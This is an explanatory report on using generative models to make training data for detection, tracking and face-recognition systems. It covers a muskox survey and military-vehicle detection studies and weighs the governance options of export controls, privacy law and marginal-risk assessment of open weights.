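# Generative models as suppliers of training data for surveillance, military and other dual-use systems

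## How generated images, video and text become training data

Synthetic data comes from a simulation or a model, while real data comes from cameras, sensors and people recording the world. Engineers have long made synthetic data by rendering scenes from 3D models, and many still do. Since about 2022 they have also been able to use generators, which are general models that produce images, video or text from a prompt. Someone who lacks photographs of lorries on mountain roads can generate images of them and use these to train a smaller, specialised model that finds lorries. This specialised model, called the downstream system, may count wildlife or check machine parts, but it may also pick out armoured vehicles or match faces in a crowd. These military and surveillance uses raise the question of whether release decisions, licences or laws should govern the flow of generated data. The steps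 from prompt to working system differ little between uses, and a wildlife survey illustrates all of them.

### A muskox detector short of photographs

Wildlife agencies count the Arctic's scattered muskox herds from helicopters and small planes, at considerable cost. A model that found the animals in aerial photographs would save much of the counting, but it would need photographs to train on. For *Lacking Data?*, Durand, Foucher and colleagues (2025) had 96. Sixty came from a drone flown over a zoo enclosure in Quebec, 35 from earlier government surveys in northern Quebec, and one from the Northwest Territories. The team searched twenty image-sharing sites for more overhead photographs of muskoxen and found none.

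One team used DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to make aerial pictures of muskoxen. A script repeatedly sent it the prompt "Herd of muskoxen seen from above with a winter background, aerial imagery" and got back pictures in batches of ten at two US cents each, or about 20 dollars for 1,000. The team quickly sorted the pictures by eye and discarded 84 per cent, leaving 160. Some of the rejected pictures showed the ground from above but the animals from the side, probably because overhead pictures of muskoxen are so rare online. In others the herd had merged into a blob, or a shadow was detached from the animal. Pictures from newer generators also needed sorting. With the same prompt, DALL-E 3 produced 160 usable pictures out of 612, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced one out of 200. The comparison somewhat favours DALL-E 2, because the team had chosen the wording to suit it.

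DALL-E 2 doesn't label where the animals are in the images it generates, so a member of the team marked every muskox by hand in both the real and the generated images. The team then cut all the images into squares of 512 by 512 pixels and kept those containing animals. The 160 generated images gave 910 squares. The 96 real ones gave 1,189, because the survey cameras record up to nearly fifty times as many pixels per image as DALL-E 2 generates.

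The team assembled eleven training sets: the 96 real photographs alone, five sets of 30 to 160 generated pictures, and five that added the same numbers of generated pictures to all the real ones. The detector trained only on real photographs is the real-only baseline, which is needed to tell whether the generated pictures helped. The team then tested each version of the detector on 996 real photographs from a separate helicopter survey in March 2023, with no generated pictures in the test set.

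### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real animals that it finds. Across the test squares, the muskox detector trained only on real pictures made 52,957 correct detections, raised 3,624 false alarms and missed 9,122 animals, which gives a precision of 52,957 / (52,957 + 3,624) = 0.94 and a recall of 52,957 / (52,957 + 9,122) = 0.85. With 96 generated pictures added to the training data, precision fell to 0.90 and recall rose to 0.93, but only the fall in precision was statistically significant. Every test square contained at least one muskox, so these figures leave out false alarms on empty tundra, which takes up most of a real survey.

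A detector attaches a confidence to each detection, and the user sets the minimum confidence to accept. Raising this threshold increases precision but lowers recall. Average precision summarizes the trade-off in one score. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate it by lowering the threshold step by step, working out precision and recall each time, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a test contains four muskoxen and a detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence.

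| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each correct box adds 0.25 to recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth muskox, which the detector never found, adds nothing. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this score over all object classes. If the same detector also looked for caribou and scored 0.51 on them, its mAP would be 0.60. Many researchers write this as 60, on the 0-to-100 scale used by Detectron2, a common software library for detection.

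Researchers choose what counts as a correct box, usually by setting a minimum overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 pixels square and a prediction of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, an overlap of 0.67. Under mAP50, a box is correct if its overlap is above 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). The shifted box is correct under mAP50 but meets only four of the ten thresholds in mAP50:95. A high mAP50 with a low mAP50:95 therefore suggests that a detector finds and names objects but draws loose boxes around them. Some researchers use much lower thresholds. In *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality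 Inspection*, Güğül, Levi and Acar (2026) prefer 0.01 for detecting hairline scratches, where a tiny shift ruins the overlap, but scores at that threshold are not comparable with mAP50.

### Labels for detection, tracking and recognition

The muskox system is a detector, so it finds each object of a given kind in an image. Training a detector requires images in which every object is labeled with a class name and a box, or at least a point.

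A tracker follows each object through a video, so its training data needs a box around each object in every frame and an identity number that stays with that object throughout. In *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge*, Kondo, Ukita and colleagues (2025) published 211 drone videos of birds, with 371,690 boxes across 108,192 frames. The boxes belong to 2,240 tracks, about 166 per track. Annotators drew them by hand, magnifying the picture and comparing neighbouring frames so that each bird kept the same number after leaving a flock. *MolmoPoint* (2026), which presents a model that points at objects in images and video, describes labelling tracks from scratch as costly and hard to check. To keep the task manageable, its human annotators each followed one designated object at a time.

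Face recognition identifies the individual in an image. A recogniser learns to rate two pictures of the same person as alike and pictures of different people as unlike, so bounding boxes alone are of little use for training it. It needs several pictures of each person, with changes of light, pose and age, and a large number of clearly different people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) describes balancing these two demands as the central difficulty in building a synthetic face collection. A plain generator struggles because two requests for "a woman of forty" produce two different women, while a method that holds the face fixed tends to produce pictures that are too much alike. ControlFace10k, a synthetic collection with three pictures for each of 3,336 invented people, met neither demand well. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), one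 picture per person is not enough to train a robust recogniser. The best synthetic collections of 2026 support recognisers that rival those trained on real photographs.

### 3D simulation against generators

In 3D simulation, someone builds a digital model of an object, places it in a virtual scene and sets its position, the camera and the light. Software then renders the picture. Because the software has the scene data, it can also record the object's exact bounding box and, in video, its exact identity, with no extra work. *Head Anchor Enhanced Detection and Association for Crowded Pedestrian Tracking* (2025) takes part of its training video from CARLA, a driving simulator, because the labels come automatically and the researchers control the conditions.

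Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a large defence programme, report in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* that detailed simulation usually requires specialists to build the models and scenes, and a great deal of computing to run. Turning a simulated vehicle to a new angle is easy, but giving it a new camouflage pattern can be laborious.

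A generator, by contrast, can add camouflage, snow, mud or fog from a few words each, and nobody has to model a vehicle. But words control the viewpoint only loosely, as the sideways muskoxen showed, and the images come without labels. A detector needs a few boxes per image, which a person or another model can add. A tracker needs someone to check identities across every frame of the generated video, so the money saved on filming may be spent on labelling.

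### Fine-tuning and conditioning

Two techniques recover some of the lost control. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is common in this field, leaves most of the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so it can be done with a single graphics processor and a few dozen pictures.

Conditioning guides the generator with an input besides text, such as an outline, a depth map or a mask that marks the region to fill. An outline fixes the object's shape and position, and the generator adds texture, light and surroundings.

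In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer IGD in Darmstadt used generated images to train a detector for pitting, the small craters that wear into the steel of ball screw drives. Such defects are rare and only an expert can label them. The team first had a vision-language model tag real photographs of pits, and built a prompt from the most common tags. They then fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, on 100 of these photographs. Without fine-tuning, FLUX produced good-looking steel surfaces but nothing resembling a real pit. Next they resized the outlines of real pits by up to a fifth, shifted them by up to 50 pixels, and had FLUX paint a new pit inside each outline on a photograph of an undamaged part. They filtered 1,000 candidates down to 420 using automatic measures of likeness to real pits and agreement with the prompt. A segmentation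 model called SAM 3 traced each painted pit to produce the labels, so nobody had to label the generated images by hand. The whole run took about eight hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

Automatic labelling can also fail. When the same team moved on to scratches on phone screens, SAM 3 drew outlines that were displaced or far too large. The team instead used the region they had set for FLUX to fill as the label, accepting that the scratch might occupy only part of it. The pipeline can extend a small labelled set but cannot replace one, because the outlines, the prompt and the fine-tuning all come from real defects that an expert had already marked.

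A generated image can take its labels from a simulation if the simulation also supplies the object's outline. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of FLUX.1 [dev] for each of 15 military vehicles, using 8 or 24 photographs per vehicle. For images guided only by a prompt, an off-the-shelf detector drew the bounding box, and the class label came from the version that had generated the image. For a second set, the team rendered 3D models of the vehicles, extracted their edges and had FLUX generate images that followed those edges. Each generated vehicle was in the same position as the rendered one, so the simulation's bounding box fit it. This second method loses the generator's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need 3D models.

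### The domain gap and domain randomisation

A system trained on synthetic data usually loses accuracy on real data. This loss, called the domain gap, can be large. In the Fraunhofer study, one detector scored 0.65 after training on real defects and 0.39 after training on generated ones alone. Synthetic images differ from photographs in texture, sensor noise, clutter and object placement, and a detector may learn to rely on rendering quirks that photographs don't have.

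Domain randomisation, an older approach from robotics, assumes that a simulation need not look real if it varies enough. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a model to locate simple shapes on a table using crude rendered images. They randomised the colours and patterns of every surface, varied the camera position and the number and position of the lights, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might appear to the model "as just another variation". On 480 webcam photographs, the model located the shapes to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, with no real images of the table in its training. Even in this simple setting, that error was roughly three or more times the 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres measured on simulated images.

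Variation still seems to matter more than realism. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, cites several studies in which more varied training images helped more than more realistic ones. This helps explain why a photorealistic image may be poor training material, and it is a problem for makers of generators, who mostly pursue realism. However, no one can list in advance every condition a deployed detector will encounter, and the reviewers doubt that the gap between training data and deployment conditions can ever close completely.

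Adding a few real photographs to a large synthetic training set often improves a detector a great deal, though nobody is sure why. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real examples stop the detector from relying on rendering quirks. They also point to evidence that detectors trained on real images and those trained on synthetic ones differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple cues into objects, so a small correction there may be enough.

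### Text, and distillation

Generated text can take fewer steps to become training data. Someone who wants a model that sorts customer messages can ask a language model for a thousand complaints and a thousand enquiries, and the request supplies each message's label. They still have to filter the messages, mix them with real ones and test the model on real messages. Language models can also write prompts for image generators, as GPT-4 did for the images of the Dutch military vehicles.

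Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The word usually refers to language models, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, but Güğül and colleagues apply it to pictures as well. A generator has been trained on a great many images, and the pictures it makes pass some of that general knowledge to the detector that trains on them. Their own system, built at the inspection company Relimetrics, learned the look of a scratch from four photographs and painted it onto 20 pictures of undamaged products, making 150 training images in all. These gave the detector varied scratches on varied surfaces to learn from, but they could not teach it facts that neither the generator nor the four photographs contained. The muskox images show the same limit. DALL-E 2 had probably been trained on very few pictures of muskoxen from above, and most of its attempts were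 useless.

### Dual use, services and open weights

A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian purposes and military, policing or harmful ones. Armed forces have an interest in synthetic data. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes defence organisations that are short of labelled data for systems such as target identification. It cites a survey of US defence staff in which 32 per cent of civilians and 13 per cent of active-duty personnel said their agency had systems in place to label data effectively.

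Depending on the task, the dual-use part may be the finished model or the method used to make it. A detector for pits in steel is no use for finding tanks, but the method behind it can be reused. The Fraunhofer and TNO teams fine-tuned the same generator by the same method for the same 2,000 steps, using different photographs. A face recogniser is dual-use as a finished product, since a system that can confirm a phone's owner can also search for a person in a crowd. Some trackers can also change use without retraining, such as one that follows people through a crowded station for either crowd safety or surveillance, while one for birds would probably need new examples before it could follow drones.

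Control over these uses depends partly on how people access the generator. The muskox team used DALL-E 2 as a service, so every request went to OpenAI's computers, and the company could log it, refuse it or close the account. FLUX.1 [dev] has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run them without the developer seeing the use. The Fraunhofer team could therefore fine-tune FLUX and generate their defect images on their own machine, and only the licence still connected them to Black Forest Labs. Many projects mix the two kinds of access. In the TNO study, OpenAI could in principle have seen the requests for descriptions of armoured vehicles in dust and haze, because GPT-4 runs only on a provider's servers, but Black Forest Labs could not see its model being used to generate the vehicle images.

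## The main positions on governing generated training data

Writers on synthetic data disagree on whether a developer or a government should be able to stop a generator from supplying a military project such as TNO's. Some would restrict military and surveillance users' access to generated data. Others would regulate generated data under the rules that already protect people whose photographs and records companies collect. Defenders of open models would mostly leave the data unregulated and regulate what people do with the systems they train on it.

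Much of the argument was developed for related subjects, such as model weights, medical records and consumer privacy, and the writers did not always extend it to training data for weapons. Several of them also hold more than one of these views.

### Restricting the flow

The case for restriction is that a shortage of images has limited who can build military recognition systems. Armed forces want to recognise other forces' equipment, but its owners seldom share photographs. Without enough images, a force cannot train a good detector, however much computing power it has. Generative models that supply the missing images weaken this limit for everyone, including buyers to whom governments would rather deny such systems.

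*Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (Mantellassi, 2024) summarises an online seminar that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held for diplomats on 29 October 2024, with speakers from industry, universities and international bodies. Wider access to data could narrow the digital divide between countries, but it could also help military AI spread by making advanced models easier to build. In regions that are still digitalising, the lack of data is a significant barrier to military AI, and synthetic data can fill that gap. Mantellassi adds that generative AI has made synthetic data available to many people and organisations without much technical expertise.

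In a box on future research, Mantellassi imagines a market in synthetic datasets where malicious actors could buy material for disruptive AI systems, and asks whether states should put some datasets, or some types of synthetic data, on their export control lists. These lists name the goods, software and information that a seller may need a licence to send abroad. Mantellassi names no dataset, threshold or buyer, and argues elsewhere in the report that states should begin by applying the concepts they already have. Export control of generated datasets has been suggested, but so far it has no firm advocate.

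Such a control could build on an argument about AI in general in *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Whittaker of the messaging organisation Signal. They observe that an AI system consists largely of familiar software and chips, which existing controls already cover, and that the data it learned from sets it apart. They therefore think American policy has wrongly focused on computing power and model weights. An executive order of October 2023 made developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that almost no model had reached. Militaries can also get better results from small models built for one task.

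The arithmetic for generated data supports critics of computing-power thresholds. The Fraunhofer team's pipeline for steel defects ran for about eight hours on one processor. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly one three-millionth of the reporting threshold. A threshold anywhere near that level would not catch someone making a training set this way.

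Khlaaf and colleagues suggest, as one possible approach, that governments widen their constraints on providing, sharing or selling data for military AI. The constraints could cover fields such as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and command and control. The proposal covers data of every kind, but one of their examples concerns generated images. In April 2024 the journalist Sam Biddle reported that Microsoft had pitched DALL-E to the US military on the grounds that its images could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield better and so find targets. Companies can also restrict the supply of data by contract, and some developers already forbid military use of their generators' output.

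Any such list would have to separate military data from civilian data. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) treats this as a problem of distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. It rates distinguishability as low for data because the same data can serve a company and an army. Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, but the steel defect and Dutch vehicle examples share a method, which supports the point.

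The problem shrinks as the data become more specific. An export officer could learn little from a thousand generated pictures of lorries on mountain roads, but ten thousand labelled images of one model of tank, seen from above, have few civilian buyers. A list limited to labelled images of named weapons would largely avoid the objection. It would also miss most of what a surveillance system needs, because shops and secret police can use the same images of pedestrians and car parks. Hickey instead prefers limits on particular weapon platforms and more exchange of information between laboratories and governments, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as the historical case.

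Even a narrow list covers only data that crosses a border. A buyer who fine-tunes an open-weights generator domestically imports only the model. Whether a trade control could work therefore depends on how hard it is for buyers to make good datasets themselves. The muskox team's sorting and hand-labelling suggest that a finished, checked dataset is worth paying for. Mantellassi also notes that industry holds most of the capacity to generate, test and evaluate synthetic datasets, and that states with fewer resources depend on it. Controlling suppliers is workable while that dependence lasts, but once it fades, a list would mostly burden sellers who obey the law.

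### Treating generated data like real data

Rules about real data generally concern where it came from and whether the people in it agreed. They are hard to apply to a generated face, which belongs to no real person, but a recogniser trained on such faces will still identify real people. Those who want equal treatment for real and generated data think the law should be based on harm and cover both.

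Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, examine the consequences for the US Federal Trade Commission, where one of them had worked. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the commission fills part of the gap with its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company promises its customers that it will use their photographs for one purpose and then trains a face recogniser on them, the commission can bring a claim of deception without proving intent to deceive. In settlements it has made companies delete both the photographs and every model trained on them, a remedy known as model deletion. Deletion may hurt a technology firm more than a fine would, because the model may be its main asset. Whitney and Norman list Everalbum, a photo-storage business, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WeightWatchers, among the companies that faced this remedy.

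If a company uses synthetic faces and nobody handed over a photograph, it has broken no promise, and a regulator has no deception to allege. If the faces came from a generator trained on real photographs, someone earlier in the supply chain may have broken a promise. But unless every company in the chain recorded where its data came from, an investigator can't trace the data back or work out which models to delete.

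Whitney and Norman test this on Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose face recognition system falsely flagged customers from certain protected groups as likely criminals. They say the system was trained on in-store camera footage that customers never agreed to share. The Federal Trade Commission acted on the ground of unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. If Rite Aid had trained on synthetic faces, unfairness would have been the only ground available. They doubt it would be enough in every case, since Rite Aid had skipped even basic risk assessments and violated an earlier settlement. These cases also end in settlements, so no court has decided how far the commission's power extends.

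The hypothetical shows a real but partial loss. The unfairness claim against Rite Aid succeeded, and the commission could have brought it regardless of the training data. The remedy also reaches only businesses, so an army or police force that trains its own recogniser escapes the commission whether the faces are generated or real.

Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic faces depend on real people. Faces rendered from 3D models start from scans of people whose consent they call ambiguous at best. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics collection contains 100,000 invented individuals built from 511 scans, only 30 of which were of Black men. One of the two had earlier built test data for face recognition with commercial software from Synthesis AI and had asked for race to vary at random. The software returned equal numbers of men and women, but most of them were white, and it lacked variations for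 Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. One trial of one product doesn't establish how common the fault is, but it shows that a buyer who asks for variety may not get it. Whitney and Norman warn of diversity-washing, in which a collection looks varied enough to quiet critics while the recogniser keeps failing the same people.

Two proposed remedies are lineage records, which would let anyone trace a dataset to its sources, and "participatory synthetic data", which the communities it depicts would make themselves. Lineage records would help regulators, but participation is harder to picture in a military programme, where the people depicted may be the enemy's.

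Gal and Lynskey (2023), in *Synthetic Data*, approach the same gap from privacy law. They argue that existing laws balance the usefulness of data against privacy, security and human rights, and that synthetic data upsets this balance. In their central example, as set out by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, data about other people show that a high-fat diet raises the risk of heart disease, and Ann belongs to a community that eats such a diet. An insurer can then infer that Ann is at risk without holding any record about her. A convincing synthetic replica of a population supports the same inference. For Gal and Lynskey, the threat to Ann's rights is the same whether the insurer used real or synthetic data, but privacy laws apply only to data that someone can link to a person.

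Lawmakers can then either extend privacy law to cover inferences drawn from other people's data or see some of the values it protects undermined. Gal and Lynskey leave open where the new balance should lie, and acknowledge that a broader law could make data much less useful. They would shift the focus of regulation from how companies collect data to its uses and effects. In this they are close to people who don't want to regulate the data itself.

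Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, replied to them and revised the position. They consider the line between real and synthetic data overdrawn, and would have regulators ask what risks a use of data creates. They also sort synthetic data by what it relies on:

- Transformed data alters real records, for example to hide identities, and stays tied to those records.
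- Augmented data adds to real records on the strength of assumptions about what is missing.
- Simulated data rests almost wholly on background knowledge of how the world works.

Simulated data can be excellent where the background knowledge is reliable, as with the rules of the board game Go, but it is poor where that knowledge is unreliable. Amazon's hiring tool, for example, learned from past résumés to prefer men. To correct this with simulated résumés from successful women, Amazon would have had to know what makes women succeed there, which its data did not show.

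The distinction carries over to surveillance and weapons. A generated picture of a lorry in fog depends on how light behaves in fog, which is well understood, but a generated video of a person behaving suspiciously depends on someone's opinion of what suspicious behaviour looks like. A tracker trained on that video would apply the opinion to real crowds. Cofone and colleagues would have companies disclose such assumptions along with the rest of the data's provenance. Examining the assumptions seems a better test than asking whether a camera took the picture, since real footage labelled by a prejudiced annotator has the same fault.

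Cofone and colleagues also note that privacy law in most countries covers only identifiable data. Transforming records to protect people from identification can therefore remove their legal protection. Augmented and simulated data are even less likely to count as personal. In health research, however, DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data personal data?* reviewed British and European rules and found that regulators presume synthetic data made from patient records to be personal unless the risk of identification is remote. DARE UK warns that this presumption may hold back research and, eventually, patient care.

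Khlaaf and colleagues take equal treatment furthest by applying it to models as well as data. They argue that commercial models could serve military purposes because they learn from personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Attackers can recover some of that information by querying the models, without access to the weights, and methods for making a model forget a person's data can expose that data further. An adversary could therefore use a commercial model to draw conclusions about a population whose data the developer had collected for other reasons. American restrictions on exporting bulk personal data do not cover models trained on such data, and Khlaaf and colleagues think they may need to. They also ask policymakers to consider removing personal data from the training of general models and separating military systems from commercial ones.

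The extraction attacks are well documented, but the final step to targeting is more speculative. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Israel's Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy as examples of harm to people. These systems used personal data to select targets in Gaza, but they are not general models, as the three acknowledge. The argument is strong for a model asked about named people, or for generated faces that resemble real ones, but weak for a picture of a tank in dust, which affects nobody's privacy. Equal treatment is therefore mainly a position about recognising and tracking people, and someone worried about tank detectors needs a different argument.

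### Leaving the data open and governing uses

Defenders of open models ask what a new technology lets people do that they could not do already. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) frames this as marginal risk, the extra risk to society from releasing a model's weights, beyond what closed models and older technology already pose. Its 25 authors include academics at Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, companies with a stake in open models. The paper is about weights, so extending its argument to the data a model produces is an inference, though a natural one.

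For training data, marginal uplift is what generated data adds beyond what the same user could get by other means. In an invented example, a detector reaches 40 mAP when trained on the few real photographs a user has, 55 when the user adds 3D simulation, and 60 when the user also adds generated images. The generated images add 5 points for this user, though a comparison with the real-only baseline would suggest 20. A second user has the same photographs but no specialists to build 3D models. If real and generated images together reach 52, this user gains 12 points. The same generator raises the score more than twice as much for the user with fewer alternatives, who may also be the one a government worries about.

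Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. An assessor identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of marginal risk, judges how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The studies covered subjects from phishing to bioweapons, but none concerned the supply of training data.

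Suppose a small armed force wants to find an opponent's vehicles from the air. It may already have drone footage, photographs from the internet and 3D simulation, while its opponent has camouflage and decoys. An assessor could establish this through desk research. The later steps of the assessment require measuring how much generated images improve the detector, and whether the opponent can repaint its vehicles faster than the force can generate images of the new paint. The force may have the advantage because generators handle new camouflage so easily, but this would need to be tested.

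The framework does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the models of early 2024 posed a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, many of which ran on a laptop or a phone, but considered it feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to make such images. By the same logic, someone who wants FLUX to stay freely available could still support limits on distributing a version fine-tuned on tanks, or a labelled dataset made with that version. That position is close to the narrow export list that would survive Hickey's objection.

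The US government adopted the same comparison in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report to the president by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After considering 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed benchmarks, and act if the risks grew. It argued that banning release would also limit the gathering of evidence. The report defines dual-use models by dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. This list is only illustrative, but it does not include surveillance or targeting.

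This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for unforeseen dangers. They also stress that developers can't take back weights once they have released them. NTIA concedes that evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone has built or released the dangerous model. Waiting for proof is sensible when the harm is slow and reversible, but it may amount to deciding against control when the harm is a capability that spreads to many armies and stays there.

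Openness has benefits, including some for the armed forces that restriction is meant to constrain. Mantellassi describes synthetic data as possible "neutral ground" for joint military projects. Allies often want to pool data but can't because it is classified. A synthetic dataset that mirrors real conditions without containing the secrets would let them develop and test systems together, and would help make their equipment compatible. It could also let states draft common norms while the practice is still new. Civilian organisations can use the same technique to share sensitive records with less risk to the people in them. There is demand for such data. Tech Policy Press' *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* cites contracts that the US Department of Homeland Security awarded to four companies in 2024 for synthetic data that keeps the patterns of real data while protecting privacy.

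Some of these benefits look smaller under scrutiny. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), which covers data sharing and the enlargement of small datasets, finds that fundamental and practical limits make synthetic data a poor fit for many of its existing or envisioned uses. One problem is a trade-off between secrecy and usefulness. Cofone and colleagues note that a dataset too close to its source can expose unusual individuals, while the noise that hides them reduces accuracy most for the groups with the fewest records. Military datasets have the same problem, since a rare vehicle or unusual manoeuvre may be both the part most worth sharing and the part that reveals a secret. These objections do not apply to generating pictures from a prompt, which needs no secret source, but they weaken the claim that controls would prevent a great deal of safe sharing.

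Mantellassi reports no consensus on whether governments need new rules and leans towards adapting existing ones. Synthetic data in the military domain mostly complicates familiar problems, such as bias, unreliability and the difficulty of tracing who is responsible for an error, and states already have ideas about what good data looks like. Strict guidelines might be premature, since a dataset can be appropriate in one operation and irresponsible in another. Realism is a common measure of quality, but it is the wrong one for a planner who wants to rehearse something that has never happened. It therefore makes more sense to base rules on the mission than on the data itself.

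Technical standards would fit into any of these schemes. According to Mantellassi, no international standard for synthetic data existed in 2024, though the IEEE and the ISO had begun work on one and the Open Data Institute had contributed to Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A record of how a dataset was made would help an export officer, a privacy regulator or a general deciding whether to trust a detector, but it would be least useful against people who have a reason to omit it.

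Governing uses depends on someone having authority over the user, a weakness its defenders seldom address. The Federal Trade Commission had that authority over Rite Aid, and a ministry can have it over its own army. But nobody has it over a hostile state, and few governments volunteer to regulate their own secret services. Outsiders may be able to influence only the supply of data and models to those users, if they can influence it at all.

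### Five questions that evidence can answer

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for the sake of open research. Much of the rest is about facts that can be checked.

Researchers can measure how much generated data adds by comparing it with 3D simulation and with a real-only baseline, under the conditions in which people will use the system. The gain may differ between detecting vehicles, tracking people and recognising faces. A small gain would remove most of the reason for restricting generated data and most of the drawbacks of doing so.

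The average gain from generated data hides differences between users. An army with drones over a battlefield collects real footage every day, and a large defence laboratory employs people who build 3D models. Restriction makes most sense if generated data mainly helps users who have neither real footage nor 3D modellers, and if some of those users are dangerous. Assessing this would require knowing who has adopted generated data, what they used before, and whether the finished system worked for them.

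Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA both describe restrictions on the use of open models as hard to enforce. Evidence of developers closing accounts, withdrawing licences or suing would count against that view. So would military projects that avoided a generator because of its terms, since they would show that terms can change behaviour without legal action. Published projects that violated a generator's terms without consequence would support that view.

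Every proposal to control generated data depends on an official, a developer or an outside researcher being able to tell that the data was used to train a system. A provider may have logs, but the user of an open model need not keep any. Researchers can test whether a finished detector or recogniser shows traces of its synthetic training, and whether those traces survive when its builder mixes in real data. If no traces remain, a rule about generated data would depend on the people it covers reporting their use of it honestly.

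The muskox survey and the steel inspection relied on the kinds of generator that a military programme can use, so a broad restriction would also affect civilian projects like these. Evidence of the burden would include how many civilian projects a given rule would stop or delay, how much they would pay to comply, and how useful their best remaining substitute would be. The burden has to be estimated for a particular rule because it depends on what the rule restricts. An export licence for labelled images of tanks would not affect wildlife agencies, while a ban on open image generators would have made the Fraunhofer team go back to collecting photographs of worn steel.

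## Generated images for classification and detection

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "goldfish", whereas a detector must also find where each object is. Researchers have run most of their tests of generated training images on classifiers, because the prompt already contains the only label a classifier needs. In some tests they train a system on generated images alone and compare it with one trained on photographs. The system trained on generated images usually does worse. In other tests they add generated images to the photographs they have and compare the result with a system trained on the photographs alone. The added images often improve performance, by an amount that depends heavily on how many photographs there were to begin with.

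For governance, results from adding generated images to real ones matter more than results from replacing real ones, because a user with a serious purpose generally has a few photographs. The muskox team, for example, had 96. Replacement matters to people who have no photographs, and it is also a demanding test of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

### Imagen and the ImageNet photographs

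ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have tuned classifiers to it for so long that improvements are hard to find. Adding images from the generators of the 2010s mostly made accuracy worse. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, reported the first clear gains across many classifiers. The Google team fine-tuned Imagen, the company's text-to-image model, on the ImageNet photographs and then generated 1.2 million images, matching the number of photographs in each class.

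A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.39 per cent of the test photographs correctly after training on photographs alone, 69.24 per cent after training on generated images alone, and 78.17 per cent after training on both. Eleven other set-ups showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 6 to 8 percentage points when generated images replaced the photographs, and rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points when they were added to them. The strongest classifiers tended to gain least.

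Adding more generated images did not always improve accuracy. In a high-resolution run, one generated image per photograph raised ResNet-50's accuracy 1.73 points above a baseline trained only on photographs. The gain shrank to 0.36 points with three per photograph and disappeared with four. With nine, accuracy fell 2.69 points below the baseline. Azizi and colleagues suspect that the generator's biases come to dominate as its images outnumber the photographs. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was still rising at nine generated images per photograph.

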